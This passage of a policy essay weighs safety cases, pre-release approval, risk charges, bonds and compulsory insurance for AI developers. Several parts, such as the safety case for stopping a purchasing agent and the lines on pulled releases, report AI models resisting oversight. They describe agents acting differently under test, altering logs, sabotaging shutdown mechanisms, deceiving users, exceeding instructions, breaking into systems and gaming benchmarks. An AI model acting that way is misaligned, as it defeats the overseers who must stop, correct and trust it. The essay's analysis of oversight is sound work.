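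The proposals on maintenance are close to the directive. A producer that failed to supply software updates could no longer argue that the defect did not exist when it released the product. The development-risk defence would remain, and courts would judge it by what knowledge was accessible rather than by what the producer knew.

The proposals would help some victims more than the directive does. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and family photographs could recover part of the value of lost data, whereas the directive excludes data with any professional use. Parents could also claim for their own psychiatric harm in some cases where a chatbot had harmed their child. The directive leaves such claims to national law. But a company with a breached server would not benefit, because the commission would continue to exclude property used only for professional purposes.

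## Can developers be made to prove it before release?

A patient whom an emergency triage model ranks too low can claim damages only after she has been hurt. A duty of prior proof would require the developer to persuade somebody that the model was acceptable before any hospital used it. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have done something similar for decades by writing safety cases.

### How a safety case works

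A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and it has since spread to aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "the purchasing agent cannot spend more than $20,000 in an hour". The evidence might be the bank's written confirmation of a payment limit. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, here because the agent has no other way to spend money. Authors sometimes leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI in which evidence is linked directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A model's failure to hack anything in a test supports that claim only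 if the testers tried hard enough and the model was not holding back, so a safety case has to include arguments for both points.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the case. For example, if the agent can order goods on credit by email, the bank's limit no longer caps what it can spend. The developer should search for defeaters and either answer them or change the system. If any remain, a named person has to decide whether to accept the risk.

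The safety case should also cover the product's whole life. An engine maker tests its engines, but it also shows how it designed them to prevent failures and how it will inspect them in service. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases focus on release, so developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because nobody has seen it do anything dangerous.

A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), the lawyer who investigated, found in *The Nimrod Review* that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had left many hazards unresolved. The independent adviser had approved their work without checking it properly. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*,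 cite research that found people in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster had similarly followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

AI could make this worse by writing fluent safety cases that nobody has understood. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person who approves a system should have to show that they understand its safety case. They would have to explain it, reason from it, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument and revise it when the facts change. The researchers devised tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

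### A safety case for stopping an agent

The claim "this agent can be stopped before it causes serious harm" is too vague to test. The developer first has to say which agent, where it works and how much harm is serious. Suppose the agent buys stock for one wholesaler, and serious harm means losing more than $50,000. The case then needs five supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
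|---|---|---|
| Losses build up slowly | The bank's limits on each payment and on the hourly total | The agent orders goods on credit |
| **Somebody notices in time (weakest evidence)** | The share of planted faults that the monitor catches | The agent behaves better in tests, or alters its log |
| The person alerted will act | Drills and a record of real stoppages | Staff dismiss an ambiguous alert |
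| The stop works | Timed tests of cancelling the agent's access to the bank and suppliers | The agent has obtained other passwords |
| The firm can cancel recent orders | Suppliers' contracts | The goods have already left the warehouse |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An agent making one payment every 25 seconds could make 144 payments in that hour. With a limit of $5,000 on each payment and no limit on the total, it could spend $720,000. A total limit of $20,000 an hour would keep the loss to $40,000, even if the problem had gone unnoticed for an hour beforehand.

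The evidence that problems will be noticed in time is the weakest because, unlike a bank's payment limit, it depends on how the agent behaves, and the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Tests with planted faults also show only how well the monitor catches problems the testers thought of. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that agents can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop them. It cites experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), who found that some leading models of the time sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task.

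Small doubts also add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%.

The developer could avoid relying on the weakest step by having the bank freeze the account automatically at the limit, so that nobody would need to notice the overspending before it stopped. This works because money is easy to count. OpenAI had no equivalent limit for the July agents because no bank or meter counts attempted break-ins. Barrett and colleagues list three further difficulties with claiming that a company can take down a programming agent in time: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's abilities while the claim is supposed to hold, and faulty code already in products that customers have bought.

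The developer cannot write the safety case alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build shutdown mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with, that deployers decide how serious a problem must be before somebody intervenes, and that whoever controls the agent's working environment be responsible for reversing its actions. The wholesaler would therefore have to supply the evidence about its staff and suppliers, and the developer would have to supply the evidence about the model. Barrett and colleagues worked through the example of a fictional robotics company that wants to use a coding agent. They found that such customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the underlying model. Frontier developers do not currently provide one.

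### Judging the proof

A developer can assess its own safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

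The guidelines include some serious internal checks. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, somebody outside the training team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run, and training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review that OpenAI requires before a model can advance from research to internal use and then to release.

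A company can decide not to release its own product. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But outsiders learn little about the releases that a company approves, and the people who decide also lose out when a release is delayed. The company can also choose who assesses the risks. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records that OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, later resigned and said that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News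 International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

A private auditor is more independent, but how much more depends on the contract. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but says it falls short of the employee-level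 access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that hire them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy at industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditing an AI model is harder than measuring pollution, but the incentives are similar.

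A public regulator can have the power to block a product's release. An American drug company tests a new drug on animals and then on growing numbers of people, in trials that the FDA can halt. It then gives its data to the agency, whose scientists examine whether the drug is safe and effective for a stated condition. The company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, and the agency can later withdraw its approval.

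Before 1962, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence, while the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Congress then required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug. Some American children were still harmed, because the manufacturer had sent tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for testing, so the 1962 law also tightened the rules on trials. A rule that covered only the release of AI models would leave a similar gap, since the July agents did their damage during a test.

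Approval does not guarantee safety. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Requiring approval can also keep useful products from people who need them. Sam Peltzman (1973) found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the number of new drugs introduced each year in the United States fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and also occurred in other countries. Kierans and colleagues argue that strict documentation and outside checks of aircraft software have helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

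### The rules so far

None of the current rules for AI gives a regulator the FDA's power to withhold approval from frontier models in general.

| Rule or proposal | Who judges | Can the judge prevent a release? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the developer; an outside certifier for some products | A certifier can refuse a certificate | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
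| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer, then the European Commission | No, but the Commission can act after release | Commission's powers began in August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor | No | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Private bodies chosen by the state | No, because certification was optional | Introduced in 2025 |
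| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Private auditors licensed by a federal agency | No prior approval; fines for violations | Draft released in June 2026, bill introduced later |
| White House Accord | The company and an outside auditor | No | Signed in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's guidelines | The company's senior leaders | They can veto a training run | Published in September 2026 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks the system and its documents against the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14 on instructions and human oversight. The developer then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and education, the developer does the assessment itself. If a product already needs outside certification under other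 EU law, as many medical devices do, a notified body does it instead. This is a private certifier that a member state has authorised. The maker of software for sorting job applications could therefore assess its own system, while the maker of the emergency model would probably need a certificate from a notified body.

The requirements for the listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. A developer that breaks its duties can then be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

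General-purpose models come under separate rules. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission uses these powers after a model's release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with this part of the Act and with California law. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers those it uses internally only in some cases.

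Illinois has gone further than other American states on audits. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this.

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that preceded the final law, a developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following that framework. If a developer promised to test its stop mechanism only once a year, the auditor could confirm that it had done so without deciding whether once a year was enough. The auditor can see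 unredacted documents and must also assess whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. The developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result, but it still chooses the auditor, which Duflo and colleagues' experiment suggests is a weakness. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

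California's SB 813, as introduced, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries. This protection encourages developers to seek certification, but it also means that a lax certifier could leave an injured person worse off than if there were no certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct, but would not itself have required any developer to hire one.

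Under the June draft bill from US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have audited large developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports a proposed penalty of $1 million per violation. NetChoice, an industry group, worried about developers' trade secrets, while the consumer group Public Citizen said the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. The two representatives have since introduced a bill that keeps the audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

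The White House Accord has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as fulfilling it. But it gives no one the power to block a model's release if an auditor finds the company's safeguards inadequate.

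Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026) describes a plan that would require every laboratory to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Shared rules would reduce developers' fear of falling behind a less careful rival. But OpenAI has not settled where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

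*The Law of Stop* found in September that no American law written for AI gave anyone the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act would create that power, but only for emergencies.

### Would a duty of proof amount to a ban?

Critics object that nobody can prove a capable model safe, so a law that demanded proof would in effect ban such models. They would be right if the standard were proof beyond reasonable doubt. They also worry that under a weaker standard the public would pay for paperwork without becoming any safer. A regulator might accept thousands of pages that only the largest companies could afford to write, or settle for proof of something easy, such as that a chatbot never swears.

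One reply is to lower the standard. The FDA approves high-risk medical devices on "reasonable assurance" that they are safe and effective, which means, among other things, that the probable benefits of the intended use outweigh the probable risks. British safety law often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. This is stricter than the Hand formula, which would require the controls in the invented example only if they cost less than $15 million a year. If a regulator treated three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the limit would be $45 million.

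This works well for ordinary accidents. Feakins and colleagues point out that for a catastrophe that could threaten humanity, even a negligible probability seems to make the risk infinite. They suggest that the British principle avoids this problem. But British regulators normally apply it only to risks below an upper limit. Above that limit, they treat the activity as unacceptable, however expensive it would be to make it safer. The Health and Safety Executive has suggested a limit for the public of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. A frontier developer cannot estimate its model's chance of causing a catastrophe well enough to show that it is under any such limit, so it could take every practicable precaution and still leave an intolerable risk.

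Drug regulators avoid much of this difficulty because trials show how often side effects occur, and a patient's liver works the same way in a trial as in ordinary treatment. An AI model, however, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Another reply is to limit the proof to a stated use. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certificates that would each allow one system to do one job in one jurisdiction. The system would need to reach a minimum score on each of five measures, including control and the quality of its records, so high accuracy could not make up for a broken stop mechanism. Officials could revoke the certificate after a serious incident. The scores would be only as reliable as the tests behind them, but the narrow scope is sensible. The wholesaler's developer could show that its agent buys chairs within fixed limits, without having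 to show that the underlying model is harmless when a chemist or a hacker uses it.

Proof before release is difficult because frontier developers sell models for almost any use. American doctors can legally prescribe a drug for conditions that the FDA has not considered, but they are trained professionals, and the drug cannot be rewritten to do something else. Anyone can ask a general-purpose chatbot for anything. A limit on use therefore protects people only if the developer or deployer can enforce it, for example by giving an AI purchasing agent access only to a few suppliers.

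The third reply is to require developers to prove that they can control a system, not that it is harmless. The safety case for the purchasing agent rests on the bank blocking its payments before the loss becomes serious, not on the agent ordering sensibly. Developers could meet this duty today for many hosted systems with tight limits. They could not meet it for an open-weight model that could cause serious harm, because they cannot stop other people's copies. The critics are right that the duty would ban the publication of such models. Whether that is a fault depends on how much harm the model could do and how useful it would be to everyone else.

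A developer that cannot prove control need not abandon the project, since it can often change the conditions under which the system is trained or used. OpenAI concluded from the July breach that it should not rely on sandboxes (closed test environments) alone to contain its most capable models. It has therefore restricted how it trains them rather than stopping, and now says the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. Similarly, a regulator could approve an agent only if it has no internet access.

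### When regulation is better than liability

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Firms know their own products better than officials do, which is usually a reason to prefer liability to rules. Suppose two developers could each buy controls for $12 million a year. The controls would prevent $15 million of expected harm at the first, which sells the agent from the invented example, but only $2 million at the second, which sells a tool that writes birthday poems. A rule that made both buy the controls would gain society $3 million from the first and lose it $10 million on the second. If both firms expected to pay for all the harm they caused, only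 the first would buy the controls, and society would avoid the $10 million loss.

Weil makes a similar case for AI liability, arguing that it uses private firms' expertise, while approval depends on regulators' expertise. But developers do not understand their own models nearly as well as a factory owner understands a boiler. They also see mainly their own incidents, whereas a regulator could have compared the break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Officials may therefore know enough to set some basic rules, such as spending limits enforced outside the model, even if they could not design a model themselves.

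Regulation is favoured when the possible harm is so large that the developer couldn't pay for it, because such a developer could leave out the controls even under strict liability. A regulator that could tell the two products apart would require the controls for the agent but not for the poem-writer.

The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit is another reason to require proof before release. Shavell had in mind harms that are spread thinly over many people, appear after many years or are hard to trace to one firm. Victims of an AI agent may not know that they have been attacked, as with two of the organisations whose systems Claude models entered. Liability is more reliable when the victim is a person with an obvious injury and a record of what the system did, as with the emergency patient.

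Liability is usually cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts spend money only after harm has occurred, while inspectors must examine safe and dangerous products alike. But only a few companies train frontier models, so examining each new model would cost little compared with the billions that developers spend. Examining every product that deployers build on those models would be far more expensive, and an agency that tried might spend most of its time on products that pose little risk.

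For AI, these considerations favour requiring proof before release for the most capable models and for agents that could do serious damage to strangers, and relying on liability for most ordinary products. The dividing line would depend on what a system can do and what it can access, and a regulator would have to reconsider that line as models improve. Illinois draws its line partly by computing power, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is easy to check but ignores what a model is used for, such as managing a bank account or writing poems.

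Shavell also argued that regulation and liability often work best together. An approved developer has little reason to do more than the regulator demanded, as Weil points out, and a regulator will overlook some dangers. Shavell therefore thought that complying with regulations should not automatically protect a firm from liability. A hospital's supplier with a valid certificate would still have to pay if it knowingly left in place a fault that the certifier had missed.

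## Could charges, bonds or compulsory insurance do what lawsuits cannot?

Liability has little effect on a developer that could never pay for the harm it might do, or that expects nobody to trace the harm to it. A government could instead make developers pay beforehand, through a tax on risk, a bond or a compulsory insurance premium. Oil drillers, petrol stations and nuclear plants have worked under such schemes for decades.

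### A tax on risk

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described factories whose smoke harmed people nearby. The owners did not pay for the damage, so they had no reason to take it into account. Pigou proposed taxing the harmful activity. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that the tax on each extra unit of the activity should ideally equal the cost that unit imposes on other people.

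A risk charge applies this idea to harm that may never happen. In the earlier invented example, the charge would be $20 million a year if the agent had no controls.

Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that a firm can often pay for an expected harm when it could not pay for the actual one. A developer with $1 billion cannot cover a $5 billion disaster, but it can pay a charge of $20 million a year for the risk. A charge also applies without anyone having to discover the harm and sue. A charge on risky tests would have applied to Anthropic even if it had not disclosed the break-ins that the victims had not noticed.

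But the money goes to the government. Unless the law set some of it aside for victims, Hugging Face would still have had to pay for its own clean-up. No fund would be large enough for the worst disasters, so the charge could only deter them.

### The invented example with a charge

In the earlier example, controls costing $12 million cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster from 0.4% to 0.1%. Suppose a charge replaces liability altogether.

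| Charge | Yearly cost to developer with controls | Yearly cost without controls | Does it buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $20 million | $32 million | $20 million | No |
| Equal to expected harm | $17 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Regulator credits the controls only with cutting the risk to 0.3% | $27 million | $20 million | No |

With a flat charge, the developer pays $20 million whatever it does, so the controls only add to its costs. If the charge is based on the expected harm, the controls reduce the charge to $5 million, and the developer saves $3 million after paying for them.

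In the last row, the controls work just as well, but the developer cannot prove it. The regulator accepts only that they cut the risk to 0.3% and charges $15 million, so the developer would spend $12 million on controls to save $5 million. It would buy them only if the regulator accepted that they cut the risk below 0.16%. A risk charge therefore rewards a developer for controls only when the developer can show that they work and the regulator can quantify the reduction in risk.

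Some controls, such as a bank's spending limit, are much easier to count than others, such as having staff watch the agent around the clock. Developers would probably spend more on the controls that lowered the charge most reliably, even if others would prevent more harm.

A flat charge can still affect whether the developer releases the agent at all. If the agent earned only $14 million a year, the developer would withdraw it, which is the right result because even with controls it costs society $17 million. But if it earned $18 million, the developer would still withdraw it to avoid a loss, even though society would gain $1 million from its release with controls.

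The regulator also has to get the overall level of risk roughly right. If it underestimated both risks tenfold, the charge would be $2 million without controls and $0.5 million with them, and the developer would not spend $12 million on controls to save $1.5 million. If it overestimated them tenfold, the developer would buy the controls but withdraw any agent that earned less than $62 million a year. Faivre and Cen consider the probability and size of an AI catastrophe inherently speculative, so errors on this scale are quite possible.

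### Combining a charge with liability

Shavell compares strict liability with a tax that depends only on how much of an activity a firm does, such as how much oil it ships. For the same amount of oil, the tax is the same for a tanker with a weak hull as for one with a strong hull. It also gives owners no reason to train their crews or install sonar, because doing so doesn't lower the tax.

A tax on computing power would have the same fault. Suppose the agent and the tool that writes birthday poems use the same amount of computing power, but the agent's expected harm is $20 million and the poem tool's is $4 million. A tax set at the average would charge each developer $12 million. The poem tool would close if it earned $10 million, although that is more than its expected harm, while the agent would stay on the market without controls if it earned $14 million, which is less than its expected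 harm.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, reply to economists who think direct limits on an activity can work better than a tax. They argue that one common reason for this view assumes the government must tax every unit at the same rate, when it could use a schedule that rises with the harm. For AI, the charge might rise steeply once an agent could use passwords or move money. Setting such a schedule would still require knowing how much harm each step adds.

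Liability does not require that knowledge, because a court only has to measure the harm that occurred. Shavell therefore concludes that the government should use liability in full and add a tax only for the harm that escapes lawsuits. If victims recovered their losses 30% of the time under strict liability, a developer without controls would expect to pay $6 million in damages, and the charge would cover the remaining $14 million. With controls, it would expect to pay $1.5 million in damages and $3.5 million in charges. Adding the $12 million cost of the controls brings the total to $17 million, which is less than the $20 million it would pay without them, so it would buy them. If the charge were a flat $14 million, the developer would not buy the controls, because it would pay $27.5 million with them and $20 million without.

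Shavell suggests that taxes are better for air pollution, where each tonne does similar damage and victims struggle to prove whose pollution harmed them. He prefers liability for oil spills and crane accidents, where the danger varies widely and firms can do a lot to reduce it. AI agents vary in danger as much as cranes do, but some of their victims, like those of air pollution, will never know whom to sue.

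### Proposals to tax AI

Most American proposals for taxing AI have aims other than safety. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-off, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, paid for by technology firms, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A developer could not lower any of these payments by making its agents easier to stop.

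Electricity is attractive to tax because utilities already meter it, whereas there is no comparable way to measure how controllable an AI agent is. In Ohio, large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they contract for, even if they use less. This requirement lasts up to 12 years and protects households from paying for power lines that nobody needed.

Faivre and Cen suggest that tax credits could reward firms that meet safety benchmarks. This would at least connect the tax to testing, but a developer might train its models to pass the benchmark. They also argue that a tax could pay for the people who do the measuring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, could receive up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year. The $20 million charge on one agent would be twice that. The FDA already funds its tobacco regulation partly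 with fees from tobacco companies.

The Democrats' new majorities might also find a tax easier to pass than a licensing system, although President Trump could veto either. The Senate can pass many tax bills by simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas opponents can block most other bills unless 60 senators vote to proceed.

### A fee for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes the proposal closest to a true risk charge. Developers that train models using more than a certain amount of computing power would pay a federal agency a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover their liability for disasters too large for private insurers. Trout describes the fee as a form of Pigouvian tax.

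A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be and use a regular survey to estimate how likely they are. Most respondents would be independent experts, but developers would also have to take part. Each person would give an estimate and predict how the others would answer, and the agency would pay more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. If the group expected 15% of respondents to put a risk at one in 250 and 30% did, that 30% would earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most of the others to be honest.

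Developers would be tempted to understate the risk to lower their own fees, so Trout proposes calculating each developer's fee without using its own answers. A developer could still lower its rivals' fees by understating the risk, but it would gain nothing unless they did the same for it.

Some of the revenue would subsidize safety research, with more going to projects that several developers chose to fund. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. A project that received $4 million from one developer would get no public money, while a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get $12 million from the government.

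Trout prefers this system to Weil's punitive damages because developers can learn from a published fee which risks to reduce. Court awards are rare and unpredictable, so they give a weaker signal, and some developers might decide to invest in good lawyers instead of safety. Unlike Weil's damages, the fee also doesn't depend on finding enough small accidents to punish.

But Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, and his sample survey question asks about the risk from a model of a given size. If every developer paid the same fee for a model of that size, extra controls would not lower a careful developer's fee. He mentions individual fees, but these would solve the problem only if the experts could judge each developer's controls. He notes that the government once set indemnity fees for nuclear plants by multiplying their maximum power output by a fixed figure, so an operator could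 reduce the fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully. Trout accepts that both the survey method and the research formula need more testing.

### Bonds

With a bond, the developer deposits money or a guarantee in advance and forfeits it if the developer fails in a duty. Suppose the developer in the invented example had to deposit $5 billion and lost all of it in a disaster. The controls would reduce its expected loss from $20 million a year to $5 million, so the developer would buy them. The bond therefore solves the problem of a developer that could not pay.

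The bond is very expensive, however. If backing it cost 2% a year, the developer would pay $100 million annually to guarantee payment for an expected harm of $20 million. The controls and the remaining expected loss would bring its total cost to $117 million a year. An agent that earned $50 million a year would be worth releasing with controls, but the cost of the bond would keep it off the market.

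If a bond costs 2% of its value a year, that cost exceeds the expected harm whenever the yearly chance of losing the bond is below 2%. Bonds therefore suit losses that are fairly likely and small enough for a firm to guarantee. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent had a one-in-20 chance each year of wasting $50,000, a bond for that amount would cost $1,000 a year, less than the expected yearly loss of $2,500.

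Bonds also suit duties that anyone can check. Suppose a start-up sells the emergency triage model with a promise of five years' support, and the hospital would need $2 million to test and install a replacement if the start-up closed. A $2 million bond would cost $40,000 a year, and the hospital would know when the updates stopped. It would be much harder to decide whether a developer had let its agents become uncontrollable and so forfeited its bond.

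### Bonds for oil and gas wells in Texas

Oil companies have a similar duty when a well is exhausted. They must seal it so that it does not leak methane or contaminate groundwater, but a small company can go bankrupt and leave an "orphan well" for the state. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all its oil and gas operators to post a bond or other financial guarantee. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study what happened next.

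The law took effect in March 2002, but each operator had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not delay the bond by choosing a later one. This let Boomhower compare the output of operators that already had bonds with that of similar operators that did not yet need them.

According to Boomhower's online appendix, the requirement raised the share of operators leaving the industry that year by about five percentage points, from roughly 11%. Among the smallest fifth of operators, 28% left, compared with 7% among the largest fifth. The smallest 80% cut production by about 5% on average, partly by transferring wells to others.

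The number of orphan wells left by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules per lease fell by about a quarter. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) per active drilling rig fell by about two-thirds, or by about half when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana to allow for wider trends. The blowout figures are less certain because he could not reliably match the accidents to individual companies.

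Some of the improvement came from companies leaving rather than becoming more careful. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of a guarantee depended partly on a driller's safety record, and that many with the worst records left the market. Larger companies with better records took over much of the production. A bond for AI developers might also drive out small firms, but it is less clear that this would make AI safer, since OpenAI, one of the largest developers, was responsible for the July breach.

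The Texas bonds were also too small to pay for sealing the wells. Under the Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* provision, a company with 100 wells must post a bond of $250,000, or $2,500 a well. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the typical cost of sealing a well at $20,000 to $180,000. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (April 2026) reported a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells in the state. The bonds could have improved the behaviour of companies near the margin while leaving most of the sealing costs unpaid.

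Companies can also sell their wells before they have to pay to seal them. The NBER summary describes research by Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman on hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. About 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year, and low-value wells tended to go to low-value firms. Five years after a transfer, idle wells were five percentage points less likely to be permanently sealed than wells that had stayed with the same operator. Wells that went to small companies had the worst record.

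An AI developer could do much the same by selling an old model and its support contracts to a firm with few assets. A bond would prevent this only if it stayed with the product and the buyer had to post a replacement bond before the sale. The amount would also have to rise with the cost of the duty, which would increase as more hospitals came to depend on the model.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance costs less than a bond because the insurer does not have to set aside the full sum for each customer. Suppose the law required the developer in the invented example to insure against the full $5 billion, and the insurer charged the expected loss plus 25% for its costs and profit. The premium would be $25 million without controls and $6.25 million with them. The developer would buy the controls, because their $12 million cost plus the lower premium comes to $18.25 million, which is less than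 the $25 million premium without them.

If the insurer could not tell whether the controls worked, it would charge $25 million either way, and the developer would leave the controls out. A risk charge has the same problem. But an insurer that misjudges the controls loses its own money, or loses customers to a competitor that judges them better, so it has a stronger reason than an official to find out whether they work.

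The amount of cover also matters. If the law required only $1 billion and the developer had nothing else to lose, the controls would reduce its premium by $3.75 million. The saving would exceed $12 million only if the cover exceeded $3.2 billion.

Liability insurance normally pays only when somebody has a valid claim. It can compensate victims when the developer cannot pay, but not victims who never discover who harmed them. Compulsory insurance therefore has to accompany liability, while a risk charge can fill some of the gap that lawsuits leave.

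### Insurance for fuel tanks

Underground tanks at petrol stations sometimes leak and pollute the water supply. American federal rules require the owners to show that they can pay for a clean-up, and many states once helped by running their own funds. Michigan created its fund in 1988 and financed it with a fee of seven-eighths of a cent on each gallon of fuel, according to the state's Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board (2013). A station that sold a million gallons would contribute $8,750 whether its tanks were new or rusting, so the fee worked like the flat charge in the invented example.

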